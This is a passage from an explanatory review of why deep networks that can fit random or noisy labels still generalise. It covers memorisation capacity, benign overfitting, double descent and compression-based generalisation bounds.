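Ketha and Ramaswamy built both probes from the corrupted labels, yet the probes often classified new images more accurately than the network did. The best probes' accuracy usually rose with the network's test accuracy, but fell less after the peak and levelled off higher. The researchers call this latent generalisation.

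Simple arithmetic suggests why this is possible. If a random class replaces 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, 64% of the images labelled "frog" still show frogs, and each of the other nine classes supplies only 4%. That group's main direction will therefore point mostly towards frogs. A classifier trained to match every label also has to fit the other 36%. This would also explain why a standard linear probe that Ketha and Ramaswamy trained on the corrupted labels did worse than VeLPIC in almost all cases with many wrong labels.

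The network itself can use this information. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the output layer's weights with VeLPIC's directions, and in most cases test accuracy improved without further training. When they continued training on the corrupted labels, much of the improvement often disappeared.

ResNet-18, the most modern of their networks, was an exception. Its later layers gave no better results than the network itself, so changing the output weights didn't help. The first probe did well on its early layers, but it had also done well on them before training. With many wrong labels, the probe was more accurate on two early layers of the untrained network than the network itself became at any point in training. Much of ResNet-18's apparent latent generalisation may therefore come from the images and the probe rather than from anything the network learned.

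### How many bits can a network store?

A label drawn at random from ten classes carries log₂ 10 bits of information, or about 3.3, so random labels for the whole CIFAR-10 training set carry about 166,000 bits. The small Inception network that fitted them has 1.65 million parameters, so it had to store only a tenth of a bit per parameter. Finding the most it can store requires much more random data.

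Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it for transformers built like GPT-2, an early language model. They generated strings of 64 tokens, the units in which language models process text, and drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token then carries 11 bits and a string carries 704. No string helps to predict another, so a network can do better than guessing only by memorising. They counted the memorised bits as

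bits = Σ (11 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct token, and the sum covers every token in the dataset. The formula comes from data compression, in which a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. A network that guesses gives each token a probability of 1/2,048 and saves nothing. One that gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 needs one bit for it and saves ten.

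Morris and colleagues then increased the number of strings until the total number of bits stored stopped rising. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the information in about 36,000 strings, or 3.65 bits per parameter. The average over all network sizes was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%. The main estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that would store the most.

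Song and Ye used the same method and got 0.785 bits per parameter. Each example consisted of four random tokens and a random label, all drawn from 115 possibilities, and they counted only the 6.8 bits in the label. The network must also distinguish the inputs from one another, which their count leaves out, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every token in a string.

Song and Ye also trained with strong weight decay and dropout. Both probably lowered the result, since Becker and colleagues found that each reduces accuracy on random labels. The small size of Song and Ye's networks is a less likely explanation. They had about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, but the smallest networks that Morris and colleagues tested, with 80,000, stored slightly more per parameter than average. The number of bits a transformer stores per parameter therefore depends on how it is trained and how the bits are counted.

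In both studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Memorising also becomes much slower as the labels take up more of a network's capacity. Song and Ye's fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data when the labels take up a tenth of the estimated capacity, and about 3,100 when they take up half.

Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on real text, which has patterns to learn, memorised individual samples until they ran out of capacity. As the dataset grew further, the networks stored less about each sample and predicted new text better. This may be because a network without room for every sample has to save space by storing what the samples have in common.

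### When memorising improves predictions

Vitaly Feldman, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), argued that a network sometimes has to memorise in order to predict well. He counts an example as memorised to the extent that the network gets its label right only because the example was in the training set:

memorisation = P(correct, trained with the example) − P(correct, trained without it)

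The argument assumes that the data have a long tail, meaning a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. Suppose that 10,000 rare kinds of image each make up one in 50,000 of all images, or 20% in total. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 3,700 of these kinds will appear exactly once. If a network can recognise such a kind only by memorising its single example, not memorising will lower its test accuracy by up to 7.4 percentage points. The network also can't distinguish useful unusual examples from mislabelled ones, so it has to fit both to benefit from the useful ones, even though memorising mislabelled examples can make it easier to fool.

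Memorising a training example can improve accuracy on new data only if the example contains information about similar cases that the rest of the training set lacks. Feldman and Zhang tested this idea in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of a dataset, so that they could compare networks trained with and without each image. Removing the highly memorised images lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of images at random. They also found test images that networks classified correctly mainly because of one similar training image.

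The penalty on memorisation helped on ImageNet but did harm on CIFAR-100, which supports the same view because CIFAR-100 has far fewer images per class. Becker and colleagues found the same harm with a transformer, so the type of network was not the cause. When they trained on subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if the subset was large. On a version of ImageNet with very few images in some classes, it left the network unable to recognise those classes. But when they added wrong labels to the full ImageNet dataset, the penalty improved accuracy substantially.

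Memorising can also be part of the task. A language model should apply the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped", but it must also store the exception "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, reduced this to a problem they could solve mathematically. Each input is a list of d normally distributed numbers. Most labels follow a hidden linear rule, while a share q are random and stand for facts. The training data look exactly like data with label noise, but the model must both apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce the stored label for every fact.

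A linear classifier can't do both, because one that had found the exact rule would get half the facts wrong. Farné and colleagues therefore studied kernel methods, which base a prediction on how similar the new input is to each training input. In high dimensions, the kernels they studied behave as if similarity were

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ₂²ρ²

ρ measures the overlap between two inputs. It is 1 if they are identical and typically about 1/√d if they are unrelated. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so 1/√d is about 0.018 and its square is about 0.0003. The first term carries information from one input to others, which is necessary for learning a rule. The second term is almost zero unless the input matches a stored one, so it can correct the answer for a single fact while hardly affecting any other.

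The best ratio μ₁/μ₂ depends on the share of labels that are facts. For a model that minimises squared errors, it is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are facts and 0.83 when 20% are. At the best ratio, the model stores every fact and still learns the rule as well as any kernel of this type can. With 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples for each input dimension, its error on the rule is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The model's disadvantage grows with more data, because it eventually needs four times as many examples to halve its error, while the best possible method needs only twice as many.

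Farné and colleagues also built a version of the task from CIFAR-10, in which cats and dogs had their true labels and 1,228 automobiles had random ones. The researchers trained convolutional networks, froze all the layers except the last, and refitted the last layer with penalties of different strengths. With random, untrained features, the network got many of the automobile labels wrong at the penalty that gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs. With the features of a trained four-layer network, it got every automobile label right at the penalty that gave the best accuracy.

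That result doesn't prove that depth was responsible, and the experimental task may be easier than the one in the theory. In the theory, facts and rule-following examples come from the same distribution, but in the experiment every fact is an automobile and every test image is a cat or a dog. A network that can tell cars from animals can therefore handle memorising and applying the rule separately.

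## Why can a model that fits noise still predict well?

The kernels that Farné and colleagues studied can fit a wrong label with little effect on their other predictions. Linear regression can do the same if it has many more weights than training examples, and in that setting mathematicians can prove when this happens.

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of an input's features, x·w, where x lists the features and w the weights. The n training inputs form a table X with one row per example and one column for each of the p features, and their labels form a list y. Fitting every example exactly, called interpolation, means finding weights that solve Xw = y. If p is larger than n and no training input is a weighted sum of the others, infinitely many choices of w solve it. Some of them predict badly on new inputs, so the model's accuracy on those inputs depends on which solution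 training finds.

### The solution that gradient descent reaches

Any solution w splits into two parts: a weighted sum of the training inputs, a, and a remainder b that is perpendicular to all of them. The remainder contributes nothing to the predictions on the training inputs, so a fits the data by itself. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of w is the squared length of a plus the squared length of b. The shortest solution therefore has b = 0, which means that w = Xᵀα for some list α of n numbers, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Substituting this into Xw = y gives XXᵀα = y, and so

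w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

This is the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent finds it without any penalty on large weights. For half the squared error on example i, the gradient is (xᵢ·w − yᵢ)xᵢ, a multiple of the input. Each step therefore adds a weighted sum of training inputs to w. If w starts at zero, it remains such a sum, and only one such sum fits all the labels. With a small enough step size, training converges to that sum.

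With a single training input (2, 1) and the label 5, the weights (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1) all fit. Gradient descent from zero moves in the direction of the input and stops at (2, 1), which is the shortest of the three and gives the larger weight to the larger feature.

This is the clearest case of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method or architecture to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. The solution also depends on the starting point. If w doesn't start at zero, training never changes any part of it perpendicular to every training input.

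In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) show the effect by fitting Legendre polynomials to noisy samples of a smooth curve. Higher-degree Legendre polynomials are smaller on average, so a high-degree wiggle of a given size needs a larger weight. The minimum-norm solution therefore fits as much of the data as possible with low-degree polynomials and includes only small high-degree contributions to pass through the noise.

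### Where the noise goes

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. They assume that each label is the output of a true linear rule plus random noise with variance σ². The result depends on how much the inputs vary along each principal component. In the favourable case, the inputs vary a lot along a few directions, which carry the signal, and only a little along a great many others, which absorb the noise.

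A rough calculation shows how weak directions do this. Suppose there are m of them, each with variance λ. The weak part of each training input then has a squared length of about mλ, and the weak parts of different inputs are almost perpendicular, as random vectors in high dimensions are. To absorb an error ε in one label, regression adds ε/(mλ) times that input's weak part to the weights. This changes the prediction on that input by ε/(mλ) × mλ = ε, which is exactly what the fit requires. On a new input, the overlap between the two weak parts has mean zero and variance mλ², so the prediction changes by a random amount with variance

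ε²/(mλ)² × mλ² = ε²/m

The n noisy labels together add about σ²n/m to the error. With 100 examples and 100,000 weak directions, that is 0.001σ².

In real data the directions differ in strength, so Bartlett and colleagues replace m with an effective number. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal components. For each k, they define

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

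Both measure how many directions share the variance that remains after the first k. If m equal directions remain, both are m, and if one of them dominates, both are close to 1. The number of strong directions, k, is the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. R is the value of R_k at that point. Up to constants, noise then adds

σ²(k/n + n/R)

to the error on new inputs. The term k/n is the ordinary cost of estimating k weights from n noisy examples, and n/R comes from the absorbed noise. With n = 100, k = 1 and R = 100,000, the sum is 0.01 + 0.001, or about 0.011σ². The model has fitted all of the noise in its training labels, and almost none of it reaches new predictions.

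Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form, so the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If the data have infinitely many directions with fixed variances, overfitting is benign only when the variances shrink barely fast enough to have a finite sum. Many more patterns of variance work if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. In that case, the variances can even fall off very quickly, as long as every direction also has a small, equal amount of extra variance.

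### How the signal can get lost

Weak directions can absorb the signal as easily as the noise. To rule this out, Bartlett and colleagues require r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance, to be small compared with n.

Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, calculate the loss exactly in an idealised case. Their inputs have one strong direction with variance γ and d weak ones with variance 1, and the labels contain no noise. The weak parts of the training inputs are exactly perpendicular and have squared length d. Every training label is 1, and the minimum-norm solution gives each training input the same weight α. Its prediction on a training input is α(γn + d), where γn comes from the strong direction that all the inputs share and d comes from the input's own weak part. Since the prediction must equal 1, α is 1/(γn + d). A new input shares only the strong direction,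 so the fraction of the signal that survives is

γn / (γn + d)

With 100 examples and 100,000 weak directions, their formulas give these results (an error of 1 is what a model gets by always answering zero):

| Variance of the strong direction, γ | r₀/n | Signal that survives | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 91% | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 0.98 |

In the last row, the weak directions would absorb label noise very well, but the model has learned almost nothing. It fits the training data perfectly by memorising each example.

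The middle row also shows that an exact fit can be the wrong aim. Doubling all the weights would restore the signal and reduce the test error from 0.25 to 0.001, although the model would then output 2 instead of 1 on every training example.

### Why error peaks where the model can only just fit the data

Noise does the most damage when there are about as many features as examples. Suppose the true label is always the first feature, and the training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), but noise has changed the second label from 1 to 1.2. The only exact solution is w = (1, 2). The second weight is large because a difference of only 0.1 in the second feature has to produce the extra 0.2 in the label. For a new input (1, 1), the model then predicts 3 instead of 1.

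If each training input gets an extra feature of its own, the inputs become (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0, 1). The minimum-norm solution is then about (0.73, 0.05, 0.27, 0.46). It still fits both labels exactly, but it predicts 0.78 for the new input (1, 1, 0, 0).

For normally distributed inputs with equal variance in all p directions, a standard result on random matrices gives the average cost of the noise. It is σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1 and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. With 100 examples:

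| Features, p | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise, in units of σ² | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.010 |

The same formula shows that more data can hurt. With 110 features, going from 50 examples to 100 raises the error due to noise from 0.85σ² to 11σ², because it brings the model close to the point where it can only just fit the data. But when all directions are equally strong, the model recovers less of the signal as p grows. Extra features lower the total error only if they are weak or help to express the true rule.

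Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found this pattern on real data and named it double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They trained a two-layer network on 10,000 MNIST images but kept the first layer fixed at its random starting weights, which turns training into linear regression on N random features. As N grew, test error first followed the textbook U-shaped curve. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the network was useless as a classifier, and then fell below the lowest point of the U. The norm of the weights also peaked at N = 10,000.

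Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to the wider choice of solutions in larger models. At the peak, few solutions fit the noisy data exactly. A larger model has many, some with much smaller norms, and these tend to be smoother functions. When they fitted functions of one variable to ten points, a scaled norm of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 random features to 159 with 4,000, and the curve became visibly smoother. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also showed double descent.

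When both layers of a network were trained on 4,000 MNIST images, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, the number of images times the number of classes. Belkin and colleagues inferred that interpolating ImageNet might take a billion parameters. That seems far too many, since Inception V3, with about 24 million, fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to where the peak will be in a deep network.

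In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches almost zero training error. They conjectured that test error can peak when this number is close to the size of the training set. Longer training raises the number, so test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single run. They found double descent in convolutional networks and transformers, both as model size increased and as training time increased.

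Why test error falls a second time during long training is in dispute. According to *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020), the second fall comes from several overlapping U-shaped curves, and even networks too small to fit the training data exactly can show it. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three MLPs on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. Only the largest showed the second fall, after about 7,000 passes through the data, although all three eventually fitted the labels about equally well. Fitting the noise completely is therefore not enough to stop it from harming predictions.

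Researchers observed double descent long before it had a name. Kubo and colleagues trace it to Vallet and colleagues, who saw it in 1989 in minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) credits Hertz and a co-author with one of the first explanations, in 1992. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) also cites work from 1990, 1998 and 2000, including a paper by Skurichina and Duin on regularising a model by adding redundant features. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked double descent because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, or used regularisation, which hides the peak.

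People who train networks with early stopping or regularisation may rarely see double descent. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, notes that the pattern appears in training without them. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions its practical relevance, because the curve depends on using the number of parameters to measure complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) supports this point with an estimate of how many parameters a network effectively uses. On CIFAR-10, once networks were large enough to fit the training data exactly, the estimate kept rising for training images but fell for test images, so by this measure the larger networks were simpler on test images.

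### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

"Predicting well" can mean coming close to the best possible accuracy or merely doing much better than guessing. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) distinguish three kinds of overfitting by what happens to test error as the number of training examples grows without limit.

| Overfitting | Test error in the limit | Example |
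|---|---|---|
| Benign | The best possible | Averaging the training labels with weights that become infinite at each training input |
| Tempered | Worse than the best possible, better than guessing | Copying the label of the nearest training input |
| Catastrophic | No better than guessing (for regression, infinite) | A polynomial with just enough terms to fit |

Kernel regression can behave in all three ways. It is equivalent to linear regression on a very long list of features, and the variances of those features again determine the outcome. If the variances fall like 1/i^α, with α above 1, Mallinar and colleagues find that the test error approaches ασ², of which σ² is unavoidable. For the Laplace kernel, α is 1 + 1/d for inputs with d dimensions, so noise adds an error of σ²/d however much data the model gets. The variances of the smoother Gaussian kernel fall much faster, and its error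 grows without limit as data is added. A penalty on large weights makes either kernel benign, but the model then no longer fits the training data exactly. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but its results matched their simulations.

These limits can be far away in practice. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) tested kernel machines on six real and two synthetic datasets. The machines interpolated the training data and still did very well on test data, even when many labels were wrong. Laplacian kernels fitted random labels easily, as deep networks do, whereas Gaussian kernels needed many more passes to fit noisy data. Mallinar and colleagues found that the higher the dimension, the larger the training set must be before the Gaussian kernel's error starts to grow, which may be why Gaussian kernels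 can look harmless on real data.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a Gaussian process, a close relative of kernel regression, to reproduce the random-label paper's results on CIFAR-10 with partly corrupted labels. The Gaussian process fits the wrong labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well. Deep networks are therefore not the only models that can fit noise without ruining their predictions.

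Deep networks that interpolate appear to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a type of convolutional network, to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. Adding more training images did not reduce the test error to the level reached with clean labels. In their classification experiments, each extra percentage point of wrong labels eventually lowered test accuracy by about one percentage point, as copying the nearest training label would. Even when the correct answer was the same for every input, an MLP trained on slightly noisy labels did not fully learn it.

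When training stopped before the networks fitted the noise, their test error on photographs of the house-number digits 0 and 1 approached zero as the dataset grew, despite many wrong labels. As in the experiments by Arpit and colleagues, the networks fitted the noise later in training, and this made their predictions worse. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size, and it remains open whether deep networks overfit benignly on some other tasks.

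### What carries over to deep networks

The theory of linear regression applies most directly to extremely wide networks. As width grows, each weight needs to move only slightly from its starting value, and the network's output becomes almost a linear function of those movements, so gradient descent behaves much as it does in linear regression. But Bartlett and colleagues point out that the features of such a network violate their theorem's assumption of independent components. For wide networks with ReLU units and inputs of fixed dimension, the kernel theory predicts tempered overfitting. Practical networks also change their features substantially during training. Lavie and colleagues describe a large gap between what researchers can prove about deep learning and what works in practice.

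Some results cover two-layer networks. Mallinar and colleagues cite a proof by Frei and colleagues that such networks can interpolate noisy labels and still get close to the best possible test error. The proof applies to certain kinds of data and requires the number of examples to be at most a constant multiple of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 3,072 dimensions, that would be a severe restriction. Kubo and colleagues cite a similar proof by Xu and colleagues for noisy clusters arranged so that no straight line separates the two classes. Kubo and colleagues also cite an exact error curve, including its peak, for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. None of these results explains why a ResNet trained on photographs predicts as well as it does.

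### Is the optimiser or the architecture responsible?

Gradient descent, its starting point and the relative sizes of the features determine which exact solution linear regression reaches. In deep networks, separating these influences requires experiments.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent with a small step size, varying only the size of the random starting weights. Training accuracy was above 99.5% in every case, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes made almost no difference. The result resembles what happens in linear regression, where training leaves part of the starting weights unchanged.

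So gradient descent can reach both good and bad solutions in the same architecture, and the details of training affect which one it finds. Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, reduced the difference from 26.5 percentage points to 4.3. A standard recipe for stochastic gradient descent, with larger steps, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, removed the difference and gave 94.2% test accuracy.

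Many researchers have credited the small random batches of stochastic gradient descent with helping networks generalise. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026), for example, reports that small batches gave a test error 1.61 percentage points lower than large ones. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), however, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues computed each step from the whole CIFAR-10 training set and, after adding explicit regularisation, matched the accuracy of stochastic training. Random batches therefore bias training towards models that predict well, but other methods can replace them.

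Chiang and colleagues trained networks without gradients in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). One of their methods repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a network classifies every training example correctly. On small training sets, the networks it found were about as accurate on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. The optimiser cannot be the reason these networks predict well, because random guessing adds no bias towards particular solutions among those that fit.

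A likely reason is that randomly initialised networks are much more likely to compute certain functions, often simple ones. Das and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this. If simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights, most of the weights that fit a few examples will also define simple functions. However, guessing weights becomes infeasible as the training set grows, so this experiment can't settle how much of a full-sized network's accuracy comes from its architecture.

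## Did the random-label result require a new theory of generalisation?

Linear regression, polynomials and kernel methods can all fit noise and still predict well, so deep networks look less exceptional than they did in 2016. Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise measure under which such large networks are simple. Wilson answers that the length of a network's shortest description is such a measure, and that theorems linking it to test error are decades old. His critics accept the theorems but doubt that they explain why trained networks predict well.

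### A preference instead of a restriction

The classical advice was to restrict the class of functions before training. Wilson recommends a soft inductive bias instead: allow every function, but prefer some to others when they fit the data equally well. His main example is a polynomial f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ trained to minimise

loss = error on the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

The penalty grows with the power j, so the model uses high powers only when the data require them. Suppose γ is 10 and the curve must pass through a single point, x = 1 and y = 1. The function x¹⁵ does this with a penalty of 10¹⁵. The solution with the smallest penalty has the weights 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on. It is almost flat near zero and has a penalty of 0.9. Dividing each feature xʲ by the square root of γʲ turns this into the minimum-norm problem of linear regression, so the penalty is a deliberate way to get the effect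 that the relative sizes of the features had there.

Wilson compared polynomials of order 2 and order 15 with a penalised polynomial of order 15 on three problems of different complexity, varying the amount of data. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others in every case. A penalised polynomial of order 150 gave sensible curves for structured data and also fitted pure noise perfectly. Wilson argues that the random-label result calls for a new theory of networks only if this polynomial's behaviour calls for a new theory as well.

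Wilson's second example is the Gaussian process that fits CIFAR-10 with partly corrupted labels. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with some functions more probable than others before any data arrive. The probability of the training labels under that distribution is called the marginal likelihood. It fell as he corrupted more labels, both for the Gaussian process and for a ResNet, whereas a parameter count would have stayed the same.

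These examples don't establish that deep networks predict well for the same reason. Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference into its loss by hand, whereas researchers have to discover a network's preferences. He says the study of how size affects those preferences is at an early stage.

### From a preference to a guarantee

The proof of the finite-class bound gave every function an equal share of the tolerated failure probability δ. Nothing requires equal shares. Choose non-negative numbers P(h) that add up to at most 1 before seeing the training data, and allow function h to mislead with probability P(h)δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives each function its own margin of error, and the failure probabilities still add up to at most δ. The result is the countable-hypothesis bound:

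gap ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

P is called a prior, but it doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs or be used in training. A badly chosen prior makes the bound looser but doesn't make it false. If P(h) is the same for every h, the formula reduces to the finite-class bound.

Computer files supply a convenient prior. Fix a program that reconstructs networks from files, and give a network with a file of L bits the value 2⁻ᴸ. If no file is the beginning of another, these values add up to at most 1, and the bound becomes

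gap ≤ √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The length of the shortest possible file is the network's Kolmogorov complexity. No general method can compute it, but the length of any file that works is an upper limit.

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and ignoring the confidence term, the bound guarantees a gap below 1 only if the file is smaller than about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes). Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 requires a file of about 1,440 bits (180 bytes). The small Inception network's weights take up 53 million bits uncompressed, so the file would have to shrink by a factor of about 370 for the bound to be informative, and by a factor of about 37,000 to guarantee a gap of 0.1.

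No compression can succeed on random labels. The labels carry about 166,000 bits, so a network that fits them almost always needs a file at least about that long, and the bound is at least 1.07. Unlike VC dimension, description length has to distinguish real labels from random ones, so it is at least a candidate for the measure that Zhang and colleagues were missing.

### What researchers have certified

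PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one function to a distribution Q over functions. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version:

average test error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over functions drawn from Q. If Q spreads evenly over 1,024 functions that are equally probable under the prior, KL(Q‖P) is smaller by ln 1,024 (ten bits) than if Q put all its probability on one of them. The bound is therefore lower for networks whose weights can vary without raising the training error.

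Dziugaite and Roy's guarantee of 16.1% error on two groups of handwritten digits is a bound of this type. For CIFAR-10, Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2022) certified an error of at most 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence, for a network with millions of parameters. Even with zero training error, a bound that low requires a description of no more than about 4,000 bits. Wilson does not say whether Lotfi and colleagues fitted the prior to part of the training data. This is legitimate if the bound uses only the remaining images, but the guarantee would then not explain why the first part of training worked.

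Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, obtained much shorter descriptions of language models. (Wilson is a co-author.) Listing a model's weights takes more space for a larger model, however little it has learned. An older method, prequential coding, transmits the training data so that the recipient can repeat the training, but the file then has to contain every unpredictable detail of the text. Requential coding transmits only the information needed to train a similar model:

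1. A student model generates numbered candidate texts from its own predictions, using random numbers that the recipient can reproduce.
2. A teacher model, trained on real text, accepts one candidate. The rule for accepting makes the accepted texts follow the teacher's distribution.
3. The file records the number of the accepted candidate. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, so it costs little when the two models make similar predictions.
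4. The student trains on the accepted text, and the process repeats. The recipient can follow every step without having the teacher.

For models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the resulting file takes up about one bit per parameter. Qiu and colleagues put its length into a bound for language models:

test loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

V is the size of the vocabulary, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and C is about L ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 20 training tokens per parameter, C ln V is about 1.5 for a file of 4 bits per parameter and about 0.37 for a file of 1 bit per parameter, compared with a loss of 10.8 from guessing uniformly.

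These bounds improve as models grow. With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, larger models had lower test loss and better bounds. When the data grew in proportion to the model, the file length per parameter fell, so the penalty shrank. Larger models also reached a given loss with shorter files. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, training loss kept falling, but the file grew, and the bound was best after about one pass.

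This is good evidence that parameter counts are misleading, but it is only indirectly relevant to the random-label puzzle, because most of these language models see each token once and never fit their training data exactly. The guarantee also covers the student rather than the teacher that learned from real text.

Bazinet and colleagues transfer a guarantee from a simple model to the original, unmodified one. The original's error is at most the simple model's error plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree, which can be measured on new images without labels. If a compressed network has a certified error of 15% and disagrees with the original on 4% of images, the original's error is at most 19%, plus a margin for sampling error.

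An ordinary test set would usually give a better guarantee, but a compression bound is useful because it connects test error to a property of the network. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) likewise argue in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* that held-out data alone gives little insight into what makes a model generalise.

### Flat solutions and their critics

Why would training find networks with short descriptions? Wilson points to flatness. A solution is flat if its weights can change a good deal before the loss rises. If a weight can vary over a range 1,000 times as wide, specifying it takes about ten bits fewer, so flat solutions are easier to compress. One way to count the sharp directions is the effective dimensionality:

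N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

The λᵢ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions, and α sets the threshold between flat and sharp. With α = 1, a model with three parameters and curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 has an N of only 1.5.

Wilson suggests that flat solutions fill a growing share of the space of weights as networks get larger, so training is more likely to end in one. He supports this with measurements in which larger trained networks had lower effective dimensionality. The success of guessing weights at random on small datasets is also consistent with this, since a random guess is most likely to land in the largest region.

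Raw curvature is a poor measure of flatness because it depends on how the network is parameterised. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function and test error unchanged. But the curvature along the incoming weights falls by a factor of 100, and the curvature along the outgoing weights rises by the same factor. Wilson accepts this criticism, which he credits to Dinh and colleagues (2017), and agrees that flatter solutions do not always generalise better. He still regards the link as real because flatness helps compression, which makes flatness a plausible part of the explanation.

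### Simple classes and simple models

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that Wilson and others have changed what "simple" means. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of functions. A class of 1,000 networks with random weights is simple because it is small, even though each network is complicated by any ordinary standard. With 50,000 images, the finite-class bound limits the generalisation gap to about 1 percentage point. In the newer accounts, a single trained network counts as simple if it has small weights, is smooth or has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects these properties to good generalisation as the classical theorems do for the simplicity of a class. They think calling these properties "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

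They add that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it. For example, Lamb and colleagues adapt existing language models to classify whether other models' answers are safe. One of their adaptations of Llama Guard 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, takes up 80 bits, with 2 bits for each of 32 layers and 16 bits for a scale. With 10,000 labelled examples, 80 bits would limit the gap to about 5 percentage points, ignoring the confidence term. The description is so short because the program that reads it already contains the original model. Without that program, describing the adapted model would take many gigabytes.

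Compression bounds depend on the language used to describe the classifier, but they remain valid if that language is fixed before anyone sees the training data. A code could reserve the single bit "0" for an excellent classifier of frogs and trucks, provided it was written before then. Lamb and colleagues meet this requirement because they fix the original model independently of the examples used in the bound.

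Compression bounds still rely on classes. Only a limited number of networks can have files of L bits or fewer, so a short file places a network in a small class, and the classical argument applies to that class. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves describe Wilson's bound as essentially Vapnik's old rule with a penalty based on description length. Once someone has fixed a code, a theorem connects a short description to a small generalisation gap.

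Their objection is much stronger against compression as an explanation. A bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, and whether they do depends on the data and on how training works. The theorem therefore replaces the question of why a network predicts well with the question of why it has a short description. Answering that requires facts about photographs, text and gradient descent that no bound contains.

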